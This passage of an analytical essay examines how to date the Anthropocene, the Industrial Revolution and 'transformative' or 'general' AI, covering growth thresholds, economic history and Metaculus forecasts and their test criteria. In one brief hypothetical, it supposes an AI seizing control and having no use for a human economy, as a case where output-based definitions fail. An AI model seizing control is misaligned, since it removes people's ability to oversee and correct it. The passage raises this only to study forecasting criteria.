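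Head and colleagues mainly argue that the size of human impacts matters more than their percentage growth. The world used more cement between 2010 and 2019 than in the whole twentieth century. People now cause nearly all of the global flow of sediment, which exceeds 300 billion tonnes a year, compared with about 73 billion in 1950 and 11 billion for most of the Holocene. The fall in the growth rate of concrete from 6.7% to 5.5% does not reduce its physical impact on a river valley. Head and colleagues are clearly right about this, and Nielsen was wrong to write in 2021 that human impacts had been "becoming weaker" since the 1950s.

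The size of the increases does not single out 1950, because anything growing at a steady percentage adds more each year than the last, so the latest increases are always the largest. Head and colleagues also hold that it doesn't matter whether growth reached its high post-war rates suddenly or gradually. If they are right, the 1950 date has to rest on something other than the size of the increases or how suddenly growth sped up.

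Their other criterion is when the Earth left the Holocene's range of natural variation. This is better because the level stays fixed while the measurements change. But their own figures suggest that it can give much earlier dates. Methane had not exceeded about 800 parts per billion in the previous 800,000 years, and it reached 801 in 1850. By 1950 the flow of sediment was already more than six times its usual Holocene level. They could reasonably answer that the date should be when many measures, not just one gas, had gone well outside their old ranges, but then someone has to decide how many measures and how far outside.

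The reply is stronger on growth rates. Head and colleagues point out that most of Nielsen's slowdowns begin around 1960 or later, so growth in those series must have been fastest shortly before then. Davies finds a similar pattern in world output, which usually grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown more slowly and unevenly since the early 1970s. Economists called the years from about 1945 to 1973 the "golden age of capitalism" well before anyone spoke of a Great Acceleration.

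Nielsen seems right that the curves do not share a sudden bend in 1950, but his critics are right that the following decades were exceptional. Population and the world economy seem to have grown unusually fast for two or three decades from mid-century, then kept growing, but more slowly.

### Counting traces in mud, coral and ice

Kuwae, Yokoyama and colleagues (2024), in *Toward defining the Anthropocene onset using a rapid increase in anthropogenic fingerprints*, approached the question using 388 records from 137 sites around the world rather than growth curves. The records include layered mud, corals, ice cores and tree rings, and most are accurate to within four years. In each one, the researchers noted when a sign of human influence first appeared or changed abruptly. A sign could be a new material such as microplastic, a species new to the site, or a chemical reading outside its pre-industrial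 range. They found 748 of these "fingerprints".

Before 1750 the count never exceeded about one new fingerprint a year per 100 records. It first passed two in 1947, ranged from 4.8 to 7.6 between 1952 and 1957, and then fell below 2.9. The researchers counted only the first few abrupt changes in each record and left out continuing trends, so the fall does not mean that human influence declined.

To date the surge, they added up the fingerprints since 1400 and looked for the year when the running total began to climb much faster. When they allowed one break in the trend, it fell in 1952. When they allowed five, the steepest stretch ran from 1953 to 1957. They repeated the analysis on 13 selections of the data and dated the main surge to 1952 ± 3 years, and earlier, smaller surges to 1876 ± 10 and 1935 ± 10.

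The single break does not depend on fallout from hydrogen bombs. It stays in 1952 without plutonium and moves only to 1950 without any radioactive traces. The date also held up without the sites that the Anthropocene Working Group had considered for its golden spike, where researchers had been looking for mid-century changes. Fallout does explain some of the close timing across regions, though. The steepest rise in every region falls between 1953 and 1958 when radioactive traces are included, but the window widens to 1949–1964 without them.

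The "± 3" measures only how much the answer varied between overlapping selections of the same data, so it can't reveal a bias that they all share. One possible bias comes from counting every fingerprint equally, so that the first speck of microplastic in a lake adds as much to the total as a change in the lake's whole population of algae. Industry brought many synthetic materials into wide use around the middle of the century, and a count of novelties will favour such a period.

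Still, novelty is part of what people mean by the Great Acceleration, and Nielsen's method isn't suited to measuring it. World plastic production went from zero in 1900 to 2 million tonnes in 1950, and nobody can calculate a growth rate from zero. The fingerprints are therefore better evidence than the 24 graphs that something happened at about the same time in many places, even if they don't measure its importance.

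A single marker can give a tighter date. Ön, Ateş and Kaiser, in *A conceptual and statistical framework for delineating the timing*, combined plutonium records from several places and dated the rise to 1953, with a range from mid-1951 to mid-1954, though they could not rule out 1952. Fly ash, however, varied by region. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues proposed an exact day, 16 July 1945, when the first atomic explosion took place. That date is so precise because it marks the explosion rather than a change in the course of population or energy use.

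### A thirty-year boom in a 500-year economy

In *Before the Great Acceleration*, Davies accepts 1952 as the start of the epoch, since that is roughly when the Earth left its Holocene conditions, but argues that the process responsible began around 1500. This process was the growth of a single world economy in which poorer regions supplied labour and raw materials to richer ones.

Davies's main example is the British Industrial Revolution. In 1832 Britain imported cotton from at least half a million hectares of land overseas, much of it worked by slaves. To replace that cotton with wool, Britain would have needed about 9 million hectares of extra pasture. The cotton mills therefore depended on a trading system that already existed, and Davies thinks the post-war boom did too. On this view, 1610, 1784 and 1952 each mark a stage of the same development, so they are not really rival dates.

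The link between the world economy and the post-war burst is looser than Davies's account suggests, though the account is an appealing way to reconcile an early onset with a late threshold. The fastest growth on record came between 1945 and 1973, when, as Davies shows, exports made up a smaller share of world output than before the First World War and many former colonies were trying to rely less on trade. Trade still grew more than fivefold between 1950 and 1973, so the boom certainly involved the world economy, but that does not establish that the world economy caused it.

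Davies dates the modern trading system from about 1500 partly because it has lasted. Davies recognises that there were earlier systems, including one that stretched across Eurasia in the thirteenth century. That system broke down in the fourteenth century, after the Black Death and the fall of China's Yuan dynasty. If it had survived, the same reasoning would presumably put the start at least two centuries earlier.

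## Transformative AI defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution

Many forecasters describe the AI they are trying to date by comparing it with the Industrial Revolution. The comparison conveys how large a change they mean, but it is a poor guide to when such a change has happened, because scholars put the start of the Industrial Revolution anywhere from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. Some forecasters have therefore replaced the comparison with a threshold for economic growth, though such a threshold gives some odd results when applied to past British figures.

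### From a comparison to a checklist

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which was deciding how much priority to give to the risks of advanced AI. He preferred "transformative AI" to "superintelligence" or "AGI" because AI might change the world without matching people at most things. For example, a system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might still speed up science enormously.

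Karnofsky thought this definition left "a great deal of room for judgment", so he added a more detailed one. AI would count as transformative if it met any of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people.
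- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The condition about jobs is the only one observers could check at the time. The others are narrative sentences in Danto's sense, because they describe a system by its later effects. An AI might design a new kind of battery in 2030, but whether the AI was transformative would depend on the effects people attributed to the battery decades later.

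Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI could become able to do most jobs years before it changed the economy much, for instance if laws barred its use in those jobs. His forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years used the detailed definition.

Three years later his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported that most readers had misunderstood the short definition. They had heard consultants and politicians promise a "fourth industrial revolution" and assumed that transformative AI meant something similar. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars. By "transformative" he meant a change at least as large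 as the one that followed the Industrial Revolution.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained that the full impact need not arrive within a few decades. Developments in AI might only "lock in" the impact by then, much as the effects of the Industrial Revolution "may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810" although most of them came later. This adds another kind of date, when the outcome became unavoidable. That date may well matter most to anyone hoping to influence the outcome, but it is also the hardest to check. A historian would have to know, for example, whether industry would have kept growing after 1810 if Britain had lost the Napoleonic Wars. In Crafts and Mills's figures, growth in income per person did not accelerate lastingly until 1822, so even perfect statistics would not have shown in 1810 that anything was guaranteed.

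### Three sizes of transformation

By the end of the 2010s, people were using "transformative" for anything from bank chatbots to the end of human labour. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining how much change is radical. The paper proposed three levels of transformative AI instead.

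| Level | What the AI could bring about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in one area of life | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important areas of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same, with extreme changes in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

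In this scheme, plain "transformative AI" only has to match the impact of electricity, and Karnofsky's concept is called "radically transformative AI". Two people who expect the same future can therefore give very different dates for "transformative AI". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI surveillance might already be good enough to be narrowly transformative if governments used it more widely, so the date for the lowest level could already have passed.

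Under these definitions, a change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the necessary will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this standard because hospitals and trade would collapse without it, but it is hard to say when it first did. A city could have gone back to gas lamps in 1890 but not in 1950, and no obvious event in between marked the change. The definitions also refer to what a technology has the *potential* to do, which observers usually learn only by watching it happen.

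Even people who expect AI to spread slowly compare it to the Industrial Revolution. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published by the AI as Normal Technology project, calls AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution." Those who expect AI to remake the world within a decade would agree. Because both groups accept this definition, we can't use it to determine which of them is right, or when either would be proved right.

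### A tenfold rise in growth

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. She defined transformative AI as software with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory" as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated that growth in gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. By analogy, transformative AI would be software that made the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, at 20–30% a year instead of 2–3%. The economy would double in less than four years at 20% growth, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

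Cotra's definition requires that the software would cause this growth if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. If it could do almost any job, but regulators kept it out of hospitals, schools and building sites, and growth stayed at 3%, the software would still be transformative by her definition, although nobody could tell from the growth figures.

Other people who use the definition tend to drop the condition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, summarises it as AI "which drives" world output to grow by about 20–30% a year, which would exclude the restricted software. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the user nostramus quoted the full definition, including the condition, as background to a question about whether AGI would come before or after world growth of 25%. Actual growth is much easier to check than hypothetical growth, but it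 can come years later or not at all.

A growth rate of 30% sounds absurd to most economists. Davidson cites a survey of experts on long-run growth, who all saw at least a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. The survey didn't ask about advanced AI or show the experts figures from before 1900.

Davidson's argument for taking 30% seriously is based on a feedback loop. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up over thousands of years. The loop broke in about 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading countries has grown by a steady 2% or so a year since 1900. If AI could replace human workers and researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth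 could speed up again. One objection he takes seriously is that a few tasks might be hard to automate and limit growth in the rest of the economy. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

### The rule applied to Britain

A rule modelled on the Industrial Revolution should at least identify the Industrial Revolution itself. Crafts and Mills's estimates for Britain, made by fitting trends with breaks in the growth rate, allow a rough test. The table shows the growth rate after each break divided by the rate before it.

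| Series and year of break | Growth before, % a year | Growth after, % a year | Growth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, 1663 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 28 |
| GDP per person, 1707 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| GDP per person, 1822 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 3.8 |
| Total GDP, 1781 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 3.4 |
| Industrial output, 1781 | 0.67 | 2.66 | 4.0 |

A tenfold rule selects only 1663, about a century before Arkwright's water frame. This result holds within the uncertainty that Crafts and Mills report. Even with the highest plausible rate before 1663 (0.06%) and the lowest afterwards (0.68%), growth rose more than elevenfold. For 1822, even the most favourable rates give only about a fivefold increase. The 1781 break in total output, close to the date that Ashton and Rostow chose, also falls far short of tenfold.

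The answer changes if the rule sets a fixed level instead of comparing neighbouring periods. Ten times the growth rate before 1663 is about 0.3% a year. Growth passed that level in 1663, slipped slightly below it in 1707, and passed it for good in 1822, so judges applying the rule strictly would have announced the transition, withdrawn the announcement, and then announced it again.

A threshold of 30% growth in a year is never reached. The fastest trend in the table for income per person is 1.03%, about a thirtieth of that. The largest jump in the record came with the Black Death, when GDP per person rose by about 36% between 1348 and 1352, or 8% a year, while total output fell because nearly half the population had died. AI could therefore repeat the growth of the Industrial Revolution exactly and still fail the test. 30% can still be a reasonable threshold for the future, since it is meant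 to be ten times today's growth rate, not ten times the rate in 1700.

This test has several limits. Cotra's rule concerns world output, but these figures are for income per person in one country. Growth there could speed up while most of the world stayed the same. Income per person also leaves out population growth, which Komlos considered central to what was new about the period. Multiples are unreliable when the starting rate is close to zero. With growth of 0.84% after 1663, an earlier rate of 0.01% would give an 84-fold increase and a rate of 0.06% a 14-fold one, although nobody could have noticed the difference between those two earlier rates in a lifetime. Crafts and Mills's break years are also less certain than they look in the table.

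World figures avoid relying on one country, but they are much rougher. In the series Davidson used, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each threshold is ten times the previous one, and none of the dates is near the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's tenfold rise does coincide with it because she started from 0.1% instead of 0.03%. If growth speeds up fairly smoothly over a long time, a forecaster can put a tenfold rise almost anywhere by choosing the starting rate.

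### Have computers already done it?

One reader of Karnofsky's later forecasts objected that computers may already have met his definition of transformative AI. By the reader's figures, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, a common dating of the Industrial Revolution, and grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. In the later period, the Soviet Union also fell, China rose, and the United Nations and the European Union were created. If that much growth and upheaval makes a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution, then one took place between 1940 and 2020, and software contributed to it.

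The reader's figures imply growth of about 1.4% a year in the earlier period and 4.3% in the later one. They do not fit well with Cotra's estimate of only about 1% world growth even after 1850, so the two seem to be using different estimates of past output. It is also doubtful that computers deserve credit for the faster growth, since the reader's figures show world output more than tripling between 1940 and 1965, when very few workers had ever used a computer.

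The objection fails against Cotra's rule, which requires growth to speed up tenfold. World growth had already passed 3% shortly after 1900, so a later average of 4.3% falls far short. But it does work against Karnofsky's short definition, which doesn't say in what respect the two transitions have to be comparable. Kuukkanen's point about historical names suggests that someone has to choose that respect, and total growth is a defensible choice.

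Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, raised a related worry in an online Q&A. He thought the Industrial Revolution was unusual because several important trends changed direction, above all the growth of income per person, but that technology probably changed more in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He was therefore unsure what AI "as transformative as the Industrial Revolution" would look like, and suspected he might have trouble labelling the decade it arrived even with a video recording of the future.

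Garfinkel's viewer has the one thing Danto's Ideal Chronicler lacked, knowledge of the future, but still can't supply a date, because hindsight doesn't help if nobody has decided what to look for.

### Who gets the credit

A growth rule for AI has to require that AI caused the growth, which is much harder to establish than the growth itself. The same reader asked what would happen if the world economy grew ten times as fast while software's share of it stayed the same. The software would be essential to the boom, but so would power stations, factories and roads. After more than a century, economists still haven't settled what caused the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that economists don't even agree on how much the steam engine contributed, and that such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies rather than a single one. When Bouscasse and colleagues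 made their model more detailed, a large part of the growth after 1810 moved from "productivity" to "structural change" in their estimates.

Traders on Manifold, a website where users bet play money, have run into this problem in a market on whether there will be a visible break in economic trends by 2028 that economists attribute to AI. One trader asked what would happen if economists attributed only a smallish part of the break to AI. The answer was that the break would count if AI's part "would itself be visible if it had happened alone". This rule is sensible, but applying it requires an economic model and an argument about the model, because no one can observe what would have happened alone. Another trader asked whether economists had to recognise the break by 2028 (a recognition date) or could recognise thirty years later that it had happened by then (a threshold date).

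Another market, Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?*, is on whether AI will make any developed country's output grow by more than 20% in a year by 2030. According to an attached note, whoever settles the market should wait for both the output figures and a reasonable analysis of the causes, for example from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. The causes are the hardest part to settle, and such institutions may never publish an analysis of them, or may publish several that disagree.

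One way around the problem is to define transformative AI by output growth alone, without specifying the cause. If world output grew by 30% in a year, very few people would doubt that AI had contributed, so this rule would probably give the right answer. It works less well for lower thresholds, since growth of 5% could come from AI, cheap energy or recovery after a war.

### Change without a boom

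A growth threshold can also miss changes that nearly everyone would call transformative. If the world economy grew by only 1% a year for 150 years, it would end up about four and a half times as large without any year of exceptional growth. Over that time, AI could still take over most decisions, gradually shift what people value, and make the new arrangements impossible to undo. The reader who objected to Karnofsky's definition thought such slow scenarios were entirely possible and included much of what worries people about AI.

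The threshold might also fail in a catastrophe. If AI seized control and had no use for a human economy, measured output might collapse. Some forecasters therefore prefer to ask when world energy use will first be 30% above its previous peak, reasoning that a hostile AI would still need power. But this measure could miss an AI that mainly made better use of the energy people already had.

In reply to the objections, Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was vague and that he could not simply hand the question to superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). But he thought the term referred to something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He also noted that Cotra's report allows for AI that transforms the world without making output grow as her definition describes. His critic replied that it was odd to forecast the year transformative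 AI would arrive when the concept was too vague for forecasters to score.

Both seem right about different uses of the term. A grant-maker who thinks there is at least a 10% chance of something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2036 has a good reason to prepare, even if the definition is imprecise. But if someone publishes a probability for a particular year, readers need a rule for judging later how good the forecast was.

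Defenders of vaguer definitions can reply that a precise rule may measure the wrong thing. If the rule is that AI must be able to do 99% of jobs that people can do remotely, the date would depend on the last few jobs, some of which might stay with humans for legal reasons long after everything important had changed. Someone who wants to know how soon safety research has to be finished would learn little from that date. This is a good reason to choose rules carefully, and perhaps to use several, but a vague definition only postpones the argument until the milestone is close, when people have more at stake in the answer.

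### What forecasters expect

Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) collects predictions of the date from volunteers. In mid-2025 the median of 155 forecasters was June 2037. A quarter of the probability fell before August 2029 and another quarter after May 2059, including 11% after 2100. By 26 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, the median of 169 forecasters had moved later, to May 2040. Forecasting closes in 2050, but the question is scheduled to resolve in 2100, which leaves time to judge the date in hindsight.

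Longterm Wiki summarises the question as one about AI that could compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years. If that summary is fair, the milestone is closer to Karnofsky's condition about science than to Cotra's rule about output, and it could arrive well before output responds.

Forecasters on another Metaculus question predict when world output will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from a slump. If output fell from 100 to 75 in a war and returned to 100 the next year, it would have grown by a third without reaching a new high. The forecasts are much later than those for transformative AI.

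| Rule | Median in mid-2025 | Median in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | June 2037 | May 2040 |
| World output 30% above its earlier peak | October 2050 | October 2059 |
| World growth averages over 6% for ten years | December 2052 | not available |

The gap between the forecast dates for transformative AI and the 30% rule grew from about 13 years to about 19. Different people answered each question, so this does not show that any one person expects a gap that long. But in October 2025, forecasters answering another Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), gave only a 58% chance that growth would reach 30% in at least one of the fifteen years after human-level AI. Many forecasters evidently think growth could stay below the threshold for fifteen years after AI matches people.

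In the last row of the table, the median for Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) is two years later than the median for a 30% jump, which is strange because 6% seems far easier to reach. Some delay is natural, since a ten-year average includes slower years, but if growth suddenly rose from 3% to 30% and stayed there, the average would pass 6% in the second year. If growth rose gradually, the average would probably pass 6% before the jump. The most likely explanation is that only 36 people answered the 6% question and they happened to be more sceptical.

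Forecasts based on the same rule can still differ widely, although a clear rule makes the contradictions visible. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that world output will not exceed 130% of its earlier peak in any year before 2043. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave him an 85% chance, implying a 15% chance of such a jump. A few months earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, which uses the same threshold and deadline, had put the chance at 45%. Metaculus' own forecasts also conflicted. In October 2025, those on its question about the date of the jump implied a 25% chance that it would happen before the end of 2035, which is inconsistent with a 15% chance before 2043.

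Economists expect much less growth than any of these thresholds require. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, the median respondent in each group of experts expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5% a year. The experts expected growth of around 4% if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, they also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs. Such AI might come close to meeting Karnofsky's condition about jobs, but growth would still be far below 20%.

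### Why growth may come late

One reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its capabilities is that earlier technologies showed the same lag. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric power to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew very quickly during the 1920s, some forty years after the power stations opened.

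David's explanation was that factory owners first used electric motors the way they had used steam engines. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then put machines wherever the work required, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter factories on a single floor. But that meant designing new buildings and new ways of working, and it rarely made sense to tear down a factory that still made money.

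Dating electrification by what the technology could do puts it in the 1880s, while dating it by productivity puts it in the 1920s. This lag of about forty years is close to the one between patents and productivity that Berg and Hudson reported for the Industrial Revolution. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and AI might spread faster because it arrives through computers that people already own and might do some of the reorganising of work itself. But hospitals, courts and building sites will probably change more slowly than software.

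Official statistics can make the lag look longer than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity dips before it climbs. For example, a firm with 100 workers might produce goods worth 100 a year, then buy a new system and take ten workers off production for a year to rewrite procedures and train their colleagues.

| | Goods sold | Know-how created, which the accounts leave out | Measured productivity | Productivity with know-how included |
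|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| During the change | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After the change | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by a third. With the know-how included, it stays level and then rises by 20%. So the official figures understate productivity while firms are investing in know-how and overstate its growth when the investment pays off. In this example, a rule requiring 30% growth in a year would wrongly trigger, but one requiring productivity to be 30% above its earlier peak would not.

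The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that many economists thought AI was already in a "productivity paradox", in which the gains from a new technology come only after many complementary innovations.

One would expect to see heavy investment alongside ordinary productivity growth near the bottom of a J-curve, but also if firms were spending heavily on a technology that will never raise productivity much. The two cases will look alike until productivity rises, or until it has failed to rise for so long that people stop expecting it to.

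## General AI defined by a list of tests

Because AI's economic effects may lag far behind its abilities, some forecasters try to date the abilities instead. They list several tests and ask when one AI will pass them all. Test results arrive quickly, and nobody has to work out how much of an economic boom AI caused. The best-known list is in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question that about 1,800 people have answered. It has four tests that a typical university graduate could easily pass. For years, AI models have been able to do most of what the tests involve, but the question is still open, largely because of its wording.

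### Four tests and one system

To count as "weakly general", a single piece of software has to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with people and machines and try to tell which is which.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande dataset. These questions depend on common sense. In "the trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", for example, the reader has to work out what was too big.
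- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system must work from images of the exam pages, and its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test, leaving only the game.

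The credit to GPT-3 looks too generous. OpenAI reported that it scored just under 90% on the original Winograd questions and about 78% on the harder WinoGrande. Even GPT-4 reached only 87.5% on WinoGrande. Models trained specially for the test had passed 90% by 2022, but they were not general-purpose chatbots. It would be very surprising if the leading models of 2026 fell short, so this condition has probably been met, but later than Mollick's count implies.

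GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, above the 2016 75th percentile of 600. But OpenAI gave it the questions as text, adding images only where a question needed them, and has not published a list of what GPT-4 trained on. Old SAT papers are widely available online, so any large model has probably trained on more than ten. Read literally, the condition might disqualify every leading model, and companies have little reason to train a new one without those papers just to satisfy it.

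### A medal that nobody can win

The Turing test is the most disputed of the four. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

No one can check whether this would have won the Loebner silver medal, because the contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded it. Metaculus' moderators have interpreted the condition as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, partly because judges in past contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. The judges in the 2025 experiment were students and people recruited online, and most were probably not experts at spotting chatbots.

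*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one where somebody is trying to make the machine fail. Judges can get better at spotting machines, while the other three conditions stay equally hard as models improve. An ordinary chatbot is also easy to unmask for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and see whether it politely refuses. A company could train a model without such habits, but the question requires a system that already exists.

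Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes three views of language models: that they have passed the Turing test and are therefore showing signs of intelligence, that they have passed it without being intelligent, and that they have not passed it.

### The last game

*Montezuma's Revenge* came out in 1984 and is notorious among AI researchers because the player must do many things in the right order before scoring any points. A program that learns by trial and error can play for a very long time without learning that it has done anything right. By 2019 researchers had written programs that explored the game thoroughly, but these needed billions of frames of play, whereas 100 hours at 60 frames a second is only 21.6 million frames.

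A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes of learning. It was still open in November 2025, when its 62 forecasters expected success in April 2026. The main question was still open when Metaculus listed it in the second half of 2026.

This probably reflects a lack of interest more than a lack of ability. Leading models can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and a company would gain little from mastering this one. Even a successful attempt could be disputed, because the condition requires the system to learn the game from the screen, and a language model may already know all 24 rooms from maps and walkthroughs online.

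The clause about a "unified" system raises further problems. Mollick's three ticks are for three different models, though this matters little, since GPT-4.5 could very likely have matched its predecessors on their tests. The harder case is a chatbot that calls on a separate game-playing program. The question's author wanted to exclude systems cobbled together from specialised parts, and suggested that a unified system could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees while playing, but a chatbot could do both while another program played the game.

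A developer could also satisfy the clause without achieving anything general, by training an existing language model further on SAT problems, Winograd questions and this one game. A single network would then handle all the tests, as the clause requires, although the extra training might well have made it worse at other things.

Geologists use one marker, the plutonium in the mud of Crawford Lake, to represent the whole Anthropocene. Metaculus instead requires an AI to pass every test on its list for weakly general AI, so the last test passed sets the date. If the other three conditions are met, the date now depends on whether anyone makes the effort to have an AI finish a video game from 1984.

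### Forecasts that went backwards

The forecasts suggest that many people noticed the wording only gradually. When a Manifold user opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median date on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. One trader bet on "no", citing the game and the unified-system requirement. The Metaculus median was 2 May 2027 by July 2025 and 23 June 2028 by June 2026. It had moved back almost 14 months in about 11 months, so the forecast wait had grown longer. Later in 2026 the median moved forward to 3 September 2027, with half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029.

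According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick pointed out in March 2026 that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The forecasts probably moved later because forecasters had first predicted roughly when AI would be impressive, and then switched to predicting when it would meet four specific conditions. Some may still be making the first kind of prediction, in which case the median mixes the two kinds in unknown proportions.

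### The stricter question

Metaculus has a second question about the first "general AI system", rather than the first "weakly general" one. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records its conditions as of February 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send pictures and sound as well as text. The judges must ask difficult questions designed to favour the humans and expose the machine. The system must also answer at least 90% of questions correctly across a wide range of academic and professional subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.

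This version fixes several faults of the weaker one. It describes the Turing test directly instead of relying on a defunct contest, and it allows "sufficiently similar" demonstrations, so the test doesn't require that exact Ferrari. A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts can settle the question. The official date is when the developers first described the system in public, even if the judgement comes much later. It is therefore a threshold date that people may only be able to fill in afterwards, and they could find that general AI arrived the previous year.

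The robot task makes the largest difference. Some reasonable definitions of AGI include manual skill, but an AI that could do all the world's office work would transform the economy and still fail this question if it couldn't build the car. The tests could also be too easy, because all the tasks are fairly short. An AI could pass every one of them and still be a poor employee because it lost track of projects that took weeks.

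In February 2026 the median for the stricter question was April 2033. Later that year it was 8 November 2030, about three years after the September 2027 median for weakly general AI. Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast for general AI. Taken literally, these medians imply that superintelligence will arrive before an AI that can assemble a model car. Medians from different groups don't have to add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. But the dates make much more sense if many forecasters were picturing something other than the written conditions.

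A question that covers one test instead of four can also have trouble. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to new forecasts by December 2024 and was awaiting resolution, with its 791 forecasters at 60%. They therefore could not account for the GPT-4.5 experiment a few months later, which was probably the most relevant evidence to appear before the deadline.

### "AGI has arrived"

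While these questions were still open, two industry leaders announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the launch the beginning of "the AGI era". Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, responded to Astra by writing that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

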